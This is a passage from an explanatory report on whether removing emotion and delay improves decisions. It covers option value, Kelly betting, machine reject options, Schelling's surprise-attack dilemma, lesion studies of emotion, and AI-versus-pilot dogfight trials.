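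Two people can therefore be equally slow because one has poor evidence and the other has good evidence but demands more of it. Only the second is being cautious, and his caution isn't a mistake if errors would do enough harm. The model leaves open whether fear or calculation set his threshold. It also describes choices that take about a second, whereas a cabinet deliberating for days can look for new evidence, which a person watching dots cannot.

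### Acts that cannot be undone

Waiting is more valuable when one choice is permanent and the other is not. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this point for natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Building on a valley today rules out preserving it later, while preserving it leaves both choices open until people know more about what each is worth. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

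Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a numerical example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now makes an average profit of $300. If the owner waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, she has a 50 percent chance of a profit worth $773 today and a 50 percent chance of spending nothing, for an average of $386. She gives up a year's income but avoids owning an $800 factory whose output is worth only $600.

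Under the usual rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, she would have built at once. McDonald and Siegel criticised the rule for this in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). But if the factory costs less than $642, she should build immediately, because the income lost by waiting outweighs the benefit of knowing the price. Pindyck adds that a firm may also have to move quickly if a competitor could take the market first.

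Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the option value in his work with Arrow is formally the same as the one Dixit and Pindyck later described for investment. This value is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion. A machine that maximized only expected value, with no aversion to loss, would still sometimes wait before doing something it could not undo.

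Few acts are as irreversible as launching a nuclear missile. Waiting keeps the choice open, but only while the missiles and someone with authority to launch them survive. A government that expects to lose both in the first few minutes of an attack gains less by waiting and has more reason to act quickly.

### Caution and ruin

A decision-maker with nothing left to learn can still have good reason to be cautious. Consider an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a player maximizing her expected wealth stakes everything on every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is about six times what she began with. But that average comes entirely from the roughly 0.6 percent chance (0.6¹⁰) that she wins all ten rounds and multiplies her money by 1,024. If she loses any round, she has nothing left.

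The physicist John Kelly found the fraction to bet for the fastest long-run growth. For an even-money bet won with probability p it is 2p − 1, which is 20 percent here. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so her typical growth per round is

1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02

or about 2 percent. Staking 5 percent brings growth of about 0.9 percent. At 40 percent growth disappears, although every single bet still has a positive expected value.

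For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and let them bet on such a coin for half an hour, with winnings capped at $250. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms, and the instructions stated the odds in bold. Even so, 28 percent went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Only 21 percent reached the cap, whereas simulated players who always staked between 10 and 20 percent of their money reached it 95 percent of the time. Staking either 5 or 40 percent lowered that rate to about 70 percent, so in this game betting too little did as much harm as betting too much.

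Haghani and Dewey note that Kelly's fraction suits someone with a particular attitude to risk, and that a player with plenty of money at home could reasonably be bolder with $25. The stronger lesson is that small risks of a loss that ends the game accumulate. A state that ran a 1 percent risk of destruction in each of 50 crises would have only a 61 percent chance of surviving them all, however good each gamble looked by itself.

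Loss aversion is different. Suppose someone can flip a fair coin to win $15 or lose $10. The flip is worth $2.50 on average, but a person who feels losses twice as strongly as gains values it at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5 and refuses. If she refuses 100 such flips, she gives up $250 on average to avoid a less than 2 percent chance of losing money overall. Even a cautious player following Kelly's rule would take a single flip if she had more than $30. In a well-known experiment with small repeated bets like these, brain-injured patients with blunted emotions earned more than healthy players. But that result is no guide to decisions in which a single loss could rule out any further bets.

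### Machines that wait

The simplest way to give a machine this kind of caution is a reject option, which lets it decline to decide when it is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work from 1970. They distinguish ambiguity, where the training data includes similar cases but the system cannot reliably tell them apart, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a blurred radar echo is ambiguous, while an unfamiliar type of missile is novel.

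As with the officer, costs determine when the machine should pass a case to a person. If a wrong decision costs $1,000 and passing the case to a person who is never wrong costs $50, the machine should decide only when its chance of error is below 5 percent. If the person is wrong 2 percent of the time, passing the case on costs $70 on average, and the limit rises to 7 percent.

Researchers also train systems to decide when to hand a case to a human, which is called learning to defer. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the aim as minimising both prediction errors and the cost of human intervention. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compares a learned rule with a crude one, under which the machine labels an image itself if its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks one of several human experts at random. The learned rule sent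 images to more suitable experts, who were substantially more accurate than those picked at random.

Handing a case over to a person completely can waste the machine's information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the machine has one clue and the person has another. Only a method that combines both clues classifies every case correctly.

These devices have a serious weakness because many of them rely on the machine's own measure of confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the quality of the rejection depends heavily on how good that measure is. A system that is wrong but highly confident will not refer the decision to a person, and an enemy may construct inputs to mislead it. When the system does refer a decision, the person needs time to answer, which brings back the delay that Hill and Gerras want to remove.

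### The race to decide faster

So far, how long to wait has depended only on the decision-maker's own costs, but a rival can change those costs. Suppose two hostile states each have the pair of sensors described above and check them once a day. A state that waits until both sensors agree will get a false alarm about once in 2,700 years, compared with about once every three years for a state that acts on one sensor.

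Suppose that deciding faster than the rival is worth 3 units to the faster state and costs the slower one 3. Each state that acts on a single sensor also adds a risk of mistaken war, which costs both states 2. The payoffs, with the first state's given first, are:

| | Second state waits | Second state acts on one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| **First state waits** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **First state acts on one sensor** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

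Each state does better by acting on one sensor, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival waits for a second sensor, and −4 instead of −5 if the rival doesn't. Both states therefore give up the second sensor and get −4, though each would have got 0 if both had kept it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and two unemotional machines would end up in it just as two frightened generals would.

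If being faster were worth only 1 unit, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. There is a race only if the advantage of speed is greater than the danger a side creates for itself by hurrying. Writers who treat speed as decisive are in effect assuming that the advantage is greater.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could start a war that neither wanted because each feared what the other feared. His example was an armed householder facing an armed burglar. If both calculate, and each knows how likely the other is to shoot out of sheer preference, their fear does not escalate. Either that likelihood is already high enough to make one of them shoot first, or neither has reason to. But if they shoot out of nervousness, each makes the other more nervous and the danger grows. This is a point in favour of machines,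 which do not get nervous.

Schelling then found that calculating players could get into the same spiral if they relied on imperfect warning systems. A player who thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept weaker evidence of one. That raises his chance of attacking by mistake, which gives the other player a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Schelling called such a warning system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". The spiral may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Even if it levels off, both sides end up with more sensitive systems than they would choose together.

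Rivals could agree to slow down, but each would have trouble checking that the other had done so. The relevant settings include what Schelling calls "how long one will wait to be 'sure'", which an inspector cannot learn by looking at a radar dish. Tennenholtz's programs that can read each other would solve the problem in theory, but secrecy is an obstacle here too. A financial exchange can impose a delay more easily because it can stop every trader at once, as happened when futures trading paused for five seconds during the Flash Crash of 2010.

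States can also make speed less valuable. Schelling reasoned that if each side were confident that its forces could survive an attack, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first, and both would have "less need to react quickly to what might prove to be a false alarm". He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

AI could shorten or lengthen the time leaders have in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) shares McDermott's worry that AI will shorten it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that faster machines could encourage pre-emption, but adds that autonomous systems might also give leaders more time by replacing worst-case guesses about an adversary's forces with nearly live information. In the model above, such information would lower the risk of mistaken war but might not end the race. If being faster were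 still worth 3 units, each state would have reason to decide sooner and use up the time it had gained.

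## Experiments on people with less emotion, more emotion or more time

Experimenters cannot produce a player who feels no fear or anger, though game theory can describe one. Researchers have instead studied people whose brain injuries blunted their emotions, taught healthy people to dampen a feeling, made them wait for it to fade, and confronted them with anger. Less emotion led to better choices in some of these experiments and worse ones in others.

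### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

A patient known as Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes because of a brain tumour. The damage centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets. He still did as well as other people, or better, on tests of intelligence, memory and attention. Yet he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa noticed that Elliot and patients like him had trouble expressing and feeling emotion. Damasio thought this caused their bad decisions.

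His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" comes from the Greek word for body). When someone considers an option, the body reproduces part of the feeling, such as a tightening stomach, that followed similar past choices. The brain can also simulate this reaction without waiting for the body. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, compare a bad feeling to an alarm bell and a good one to a beacon. These signals let a person discard most options at once and reason only about the few that remain.

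If Damasio is right, removing emotion can make hesitation worse. A person without emotional signals has to reason through every option, and Damasio expected such a person either to procrastinate endlessly or to pick something anyone else would dismiss immediately.

### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues devised the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce Elliot's difficulty in the laboratory. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and sees four decks of cards. Each card pays a fixed amount, and some cards also carry a loss. The player may switch decks at any time and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original gains and losses:

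| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who took all 100 cards from A or B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan, while someone who took them all from C or D would earn $2,500. The decks with the bigger gains per card are therefore the bad ones, but a player can find this out only by trying them.

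In the first experiment, six patients with ventromedial damage and 44 healthy people played. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept preferring A and B to the end, and Elliot did no better on later attempts.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara and colleagues (1997) then asked whether healthy players were acting on a feeling or on a conclusion they had reached. They tested ten healthy people and six patients. Before each choice they measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, so it is a sign of arousal. They also interrupted the game every ten cards to ask the players what they knew about it.

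By about the 50th card the healthy players had a hunch about which decks were risky, and by about the 80th most of them could explain why. Bechara and colleagues reported that, even before the hunch, these players had begun to choose the better decks and to sweat more before risky choices. About 30 percent of the healthy players never managed to explain the game but still played well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. None of the patients began to sweat before a risky choice, although such patients still sweated in response to wins and losses.

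### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the players had known more than they told the experimenters. Bechara's team had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with these questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one.

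The broad questions produced much the same results as in 1997. But with the questionnaire, most students could already name one of the best decks when first asked, after 20 cards. Nearly everyone who chose well could also report enough about the gains and losses to justify the choice. The students knew which decks were best more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring the others.

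"Best" here meant best on the cards a player had seen so far, so early in the game it could mean A or B. In their exchange with Bechara's team, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that by the 50th card at least 80 percent of their players knew that C and D were the good decks. The sweating might therefore have resulted from what the players knew. But Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating, so they could not show that the knowledge came first.

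Sweating also may not signal a bad choice, because decks A and B have the widest swings as well as the worst averages. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and others in which the good decks had the widest swings. Players sweated more before choosing the good decks, but chose them anyway.

Bechara and colleagues answered that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal accompanies players' knowledge, and does not require players to be ignorant. They argued that only a missing signal explains why patients choose decks that they know to be bad. The reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the 1997 one, which was that a nonconscious bias guides people before they know anything.

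Maia and McClelland suggested instead that the patients had trouble changing course. Deck B pays $100 again and again before its first $1,250 loss, so players learn to like it and then have to abandon it. People with ventromedial damage often fail to make this kind of switch even in very simple tasks, where touching one pattern on a screen wins points until the experimenter reverses the rule. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues replied that changing course requires an emotional stop signal. Maia and McClelland pointed out that the damaged area has direct connections to the striatum, a part of the brain that helps select actions, so a signal would not need to travel through the body.

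Later work has not supported the strong version of the hypothesis. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success at the task, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between players. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several further tests that did not support the hypothesis. It also describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which players did well although they sweated no more before one deck than another.

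The idea still has defenders. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* calls emotions necessary for sound financial decisions. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes a more modest version, in which emotion comes before explicit knowledge and helps it develop.

The patients' poor choices are better established than the reason for them. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory, also impairs play, as Bechara and colleagues accept. So a bad score on the Iowa task doesn't by itself show that a player lacks emotion. A short program with no emotion could also do well, since it could keep a running average of each deck's results and would soon settle on C or D. Researchers have since given the game to language models too.

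### Twenty bets on a coin

In 2005 some of the same researchers helped to design a game that patients like Elliot ought to win. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each player $20 in play money, to exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, the player could keep a dollar or invest it in a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so a dollar invested returned $1.25 on average. A player who invested every time had only a 13 percent chance of ending with less than the original $20.

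Fifteen patients had damage in brain areas that support emotion: eight in the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the ventromedial area), four in the right insula or somatosensory cortex, and three in the amygdala. Nineteen healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain also played.

| | Damage to emotion-related areas | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of rounds invested** | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
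| **Share invested after a loss** | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| **Share invested after a win** | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| **Average final amount** | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All the groups began by investing often. The healthy players and the patients whose brain damage was outside emotion-related areas then grew more cautious, especially after losing, although earlier coin tosses did not affect later ones. The patients with damage to emotion-related areas invested just as readily after a loss as after a win.

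The final amounts overstate the benefit of blunted emotion. Each investment gained 25 cents on average, so players who invested in 83.7 percent of rounds could expect to finish with about $24.20, and players who invested in 57.6 percent with about $22.90. Blunted emotion therefore added about $1.30 to expected earnings, and the rest of the $2.90 gap was luck. Luck also explains why the patients with damage elsewhere finished last, even though they invested slightly more often than the healthy players and could expect about $23.

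All the patients in the group that did best had previously done badly at the Iowa task. Carrying on after a loss may help explain both results. It is a good strategy when every bet is favourable and the odds are known. When the odds are unknown, a loss can be a sign that the deck is bad, and a player who ignores it will go on losing. Shiv and colleagues make a similar distinction between known and unknown odds, though they say they don't know whether the brain handles the two differently. A military crisis is more like the decks than the coin, since nobody in it knows the odds.

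The result has had little direct replication. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005) extended the question to people dependent on drugs or alcohol, but they were the same team that reported the original result. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes a different betting task, in which one patient with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain had an advantage over other players. His advantage did not come only from betting more, and less biased choices may have helped.

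Bechara speculated that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who either control their emotions unusually well or feel them less intensely. The patients had been chosen for a game that rewarded their boldness. Shiv stressed that damage to the emotional side of the brain harms people's lives, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Baba Shiv*.

### The amygdala and the fear of losing

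Investing less after a loss is not quite the same as loss aversion, which can make someone refuse even a first bet. De Martino and colleagues (2010), in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*, measured loss aversion directly in two people with a rare kind of damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is a small, deep brain structure involved in fear. The patients accepted or refused various bets that could win or lose money.

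Caltech describes one of the bets as an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. It is worth $2.50 on average, but most people refuse it. Both patients took such bets much more often than healthy people of the same age and education. They still preferred bets with higher average payoffs and responded to changes in risk.

It is less certain whether the amygdala produces loss aversion. Canessa and Motterlini (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, note that a well-known brain-scanning study did not find the amygdala involved, which conflicts with the two patients' behaviour. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* describes a game in which approaching a reward risked a loss. The players included one patient with damage only to the amygdala and one with damage only to the hippocampus, a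 neighbouring structure. The hippocampal damage changed how readily a player approached as the possible loss grew, but the amygdala damage did not.

Damage to the amygdala, one of the brain structures that respond to threat, also does not remove every bias that psychologists link to emotion. People tend to choose differently when they see the same options described as losses instead of gains. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) found in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* that two patients without a working amygdala were as susceptible to this as anyone else, although they gambled more overall.

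### Unfair offers and moral dilemmas

For *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2007), Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had seven patients with this damage, which blunts emotion, play the ultimatum game. The patients decided whether to accept shares of $10, and they rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain did. If anger makes people reject unfair offers, the patients should have accepted more of them.

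Koenigs and Tranel pointed out that patients with ventromedial damage often seem emotionally flat but can also be irritable and lose their temper when frustrated. They may have lost the ability to regulate anger, in which case a small, unfair offer would provoke them more than it would other people.

Another explanation is that such patients may have trouble valuing a reward they can't see, with or without extra anger. Moretti and colleagues, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2009), found that the patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but accepted about as often when the cash lay in front of them.

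A sedative had the reverse effect. Gospic and colleagues, in *Limbic Justice* (2011), gave healthy people either a placebo or oxazepam, which reduces anxiety. The drug weakened the amygdala's response to unfair offers and cut the rejection rate from about 38 percent to 19 percent. People who took it still thought the offers unfair but were less inclined to punish the proposer at their own expense.

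In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues had six patients with ventromedial damage read dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a parent can keep a crying baby from giving everyone away only by smothering it. The patients were more willing than other people to endorse the harm. But when the harm served only someone's selfish convenience, they condemned it as firmly as healthy people did.

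Patients with similar injuries gave up money to punish unfairness and also endorsed sacrificing a life for a better overall outcome. Losing emotion did not simply make them calculating, since they would then have taken the money, or simply impulsive or callous, since they would then have approved of the selfish killings too. The moral dilemmas do suggest that feeling helps people keep to certain limits. This counts against the claim that machines without feelings will show more restraint, unless somebody programs those limits into them.

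A related injury affected trust. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another person, who may return some of it. Healthy people risk less on another person than on a chance device, perhaps because betrayal feels worse than bad luck. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients with ventromedial damage risked about as much on a person as on chance. They invested more than healthy players did with a person, but no more with a chance device. Of the lesion studies, this one comes closest to isolating what makes a decision strategic, which is that the outcome depends on someone with interests of their own.

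"Less emotion" covers several different conditions. A patient may feel less fear before a loss, control anger poorly, respond weakly to a distant reward, or have no particular reaction to betrayal. Each condition affects different decisions, and reducing one feeling may leave another relatively stronger. A machine with no feelings is unlike any of these patients, whose remaining emotions still influence what they do.

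### Thinking like a trader

Healthy people can reduce an emotional reaction. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, in *Thinking Like a Trader Selectively Reduces Individuals' Loss Aversion* (2009), asked people to choose between a sure amount and a gamble for real money. In some rounds they treated each choice as the only one, and in others they imagined being traders making many choices, so that a single loss mattered little.

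Thinking like a trader made people less loss averse and reduced their sweating after losses relative to wins. People who sweated more after losses than after wins tended to be more loss averse to begin with, which fits the idea that arousal contributes to loss aversion. In a follow-up that Canessa and Motterlini cite, strategies like this lowered loss aversion and the amygdala's response to losses.

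This doesn't prove that calming people improved their choices, because the instruction also told them to consider their bets together, which is itself a sound reason to accept favourable ones. A person could follow that reasoning without first becoming calmer, and the new way of thinking might then have reduced the reaction to losses. The experiment does show that a few sentences of instruction can produce part of the detachment that advocates of machine decisions want.

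Loss aversion is common enough that the instruction could apply widely. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), in *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion*, list evidence for it in young and elderly people, taxi drivers, capuchin monkeys and even professional traders. Emotion unrelated to a decision can also change how loss averse people are. *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals* describes an experiment in which people saw emotional faces before unrelated gambles. The faces made people with low anxiety more loss averse, and the amygdala responded differently to possible losses after an emotional face than after a neutral one.

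### Sleeping on it

Waiting is a simpler way to reduce anger. In an ultimatum experiment reported in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel had some responders answer at once and others after about ten minutes. Those who answered at once accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers, while those who waited accepted between 60 and 80 percent.

That is a very large effect for a ten-minute wait, and other experiments have not found it consistently. In *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game* (2001), Bosman and colleagues had responders wait an hour, which did not change how often they rejected offers. Oechssler and colleagues used a 24-hour wait in a large internet experiment, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015). The wait reduced rejections when people bargained over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they bargained over ordinary sums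 of cash. Delay may help most when people have something substantial to think about, but this is only a guess because the three experiments differ in so many ways.

A cooling-off period may come too late if it begins after the first angry decision. In *The Enduring Impact of Transient Emotions on Decision Making* (2009), Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely used film clips to make people angry or happy before they received an unfair offer. The angry people rejected it more often, and they kept rejecting unfair offers after the anger had worn off, apparently because they took their earlier behaviour as a guide.

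Making people hurry has not reliably changed their character either. An influential 2012 experiment by Rand and colleagues suggested that people contribute more to a common fund when they have to decide within ten seconds. Twenty-one laboratories later repeated a version of it with more than 3,000 people and found almost no difference between hurrying and waiting when they included all participants in the analysis. Many participants had missed the deadline, so the test was imperfect. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people are naturally kinder or crueller when they have no time to think.

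Even if delay makes people accept more offers, it isn't obvious that they decide better. A responder who accepts $1 of $10 leaves with a dollar more than one who refuses. But if proposers know that responders always cool down before answering, they can safely offer $1 to everyone. A fixed waiting period that prevents rash retaliation might therefore also weaken the threat of it.

### Anger across the table

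One person's anger can also change what the other side does. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead, students sold mobile phones through a computer to a buyer whose messages showed anger, happiness or neither. They gave up more to an angry buyer than to a happy one.

A second experiment suggested that the students lowered their demands because they took the buyer's anger as a sign that he would not pay much more. His anger had no such effect when he was already making large concessions, because his offers then gave the students better information about his limit.

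The buyer in these experiments was a computer sending scripted messages, but the students believed it was a person. De Melo and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents on Negotiations with Humans* (2011), using a visible computer character with an expressive face. People again conceded more to the angry character. A machine can therefore gain from showing anger it doesn't feel, at least against students in a brief negotiation.

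Faked anger can fail between people who meet face to face. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and van Kleef compared anger that people merely put on with anger they had worked up in themselves before showing it. Counterparts trusted the put-on anger less and responded with higher demands, but they made lower demands when the anger was worked up. An actress's scripted anger did raise offers in Reed and DeScioli's experiment, but the players saw only a short video and could not question her.

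Anger that wins a concession can still do harm after the bargaining ends. Wang, Northcraft and van Kleef, in *Beyond Negotiated Outcomes* (2012), found that people who conceded to an angry partner sometimes retaliated afterwards in ways the partner could not see. A government that counted only the immediate concession would overestimate what its show of anger had achieved.

### Small samples and small stakes

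Damage confined to one of these areas is rare, so the patient groups are very small. If one healthy adult in five shows almost no loss aversion, there is a 1 in 25 chance that two people picked at random would both show almost none. De Martino's two patients therefore give good reason to suspect that the amygdala plays a role in loss aversion, but not much more than that, especially since other patients with amygdala damage have behaved differently in other tasks. Shiv's comparison is stronger evidence because it involved 15 patients and found a gap of 26 percentage points in how often people invested, which is hard to attribute to chance.

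The studies are also not fully independent. Shiv's, Bechara's and Koenigs's teams all drew on the same patient registry at the University of Iowa, so some of the same people may have played several of the games. The injuries can also affect more than the emotional processes being studied. Maia and McClelland note that ventromedial damage can cover a region with nearly a dozen distinct parts. Two of Shiv's three amygdala patients also had severe memory loss, though excluding them did not change the result.

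Small groups are most useful for refuting general claims. If a few patients who feel little emotion choose badly and a few others bet well, that is enough to show that less emotion neither always improves decisions nor always worsens them. But groups this small can't show how often either result would occur among commanders, who have healthy brains and years of training.

The stakes also limit the evidence. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen and colleagues, 2011) reports on games played in villages in northeast India for sums of up to several months' wages. Responders rejected low offers much less often as the amounts rose. People who would give up a few dollars out of anger may thus accept a low offer when rejecting it would cost them much more. But fear could grow with the stakes, and no laboratory can ethically frighten people as much as a report of incoming missiles would.

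In most of these decisions, players also risked only their own winnings. The patients who endorsed smothering the baby were judging a story. In Shiv's game, losing all 20 bets would have cost a player only the gift certificate, so steady betting never risked the kind of ruin that makes caution sensible in war.

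## Contests and markets where people and machines can be compared

Machines have beaten experts at air combat, poker and trading. These results are the best evidence that machines make better decisions, but they don't by themselves show that lack of emotion was the reason, because the machines also had fast reactions, computing power and enormous amounts of practice.

### Five dogfights in a simulator

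In August 2020 DARPA, a US military research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight competition with five simulated duels between an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and an AI agent built by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. The agent won all five, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Banger was an experienced pilot who had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

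*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers trained the best of the agents that competitors practised against. The agent tried manoeuvres, received rewards for good results, and gradually favoured the manoeuvres that brought more reward. It fought earlier versions of itself, and once it was winning often enough, the organisers added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and continued training. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more duels than any pilot could in a career.

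Heron's agent won mainly by firing its gun as the two aircraft flew head-on toward each other. A US Navy squadron commander explained in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules forbid this shot because the aircraft could collide, so pilots don't get into the habit of taking it. They would also have only about three seconds to aim and fire while avoiding the other aircraft. The agent made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none, which is probably why some accounts give the score as 15–0.

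The rule is also useful in combat. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* notes, but a simulated aircraft loses nothing by taking that risk.

Banger was not in danger, because he sat on the ground in a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the force of the turns. Danger may still have influenced him indirectly, since he formed his habits in real flight, where collisions kill people. But the agent also aimed better than a person could and had practised a shot that Banger had not, so its lack of fear may not explain its win.

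The agent also had better information. It received the exact state of both aircraft directly, while Banger had to read much of the same data off a headset display as he flew. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aiming "superhuman" but said that no one has such perfect information in a real fight. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* notes that the contest also left out missiles, radar, wingmen and fuel concerns.

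### AI in real aircraft

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA made 21 test flights with AI agents controlling the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots aboard never had to switch the AI off, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

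Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the programme's managers refused to say how often the AI won. The flights therefore show that the AI could dogfight without an accident, but not that it fought better than the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* explains that developers had also added restrictions missing from the earlier simulations, including limits on manoeuvres that could break the aircraft. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary whom Hill and Gerras quote, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 while it chased a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

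Later tests have removed some of the simulator's simplifications. In 2026 an agent on the X-62A used noisy data from a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a live aircraft in eight flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an AI agent in long-range combat against a crewed fighter. The agent did the manoeuvring and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that Saab has since flown agents of its own.

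In July 2026 DARPA announced that AI was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, again with a pilot aboard. But the programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about performance and trustworthiness in the confusion of modern war (DARPA, 2026).

### How the poker programs chose their play

Poker resembles the strategic decisions in this debate more than a simulated dogfight does, because poker players hide information and bluff. A good player has to bluff sometimes, but not so often that opponents profit by always calling (matching the bet to see the cards).

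Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with an unbeatable hand or with nothing. Her opponent can pay $100 to call, and he wins $200 if she is bluffing. If a share q of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

If a third of her bets are bluffs, he gains nothing on average whether he calls or folds. If she gets angry and starts bluffing on half of them, he can call every bet and make an average of $50 on each.

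Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built programs that calculate such frequencies for a whole game. Libratus played two-player poker with no limit on bets. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe three parts:

1. Before the match, Libratus played a simplified version of poker against itself. After each hand it calculated how much more each alternative action would have won. Computer scientists call this shortfall "regret", though it is only a number. Actions with more accumulated regret became more likely in later hands, and the program's average play became the blueprint for its strategy.
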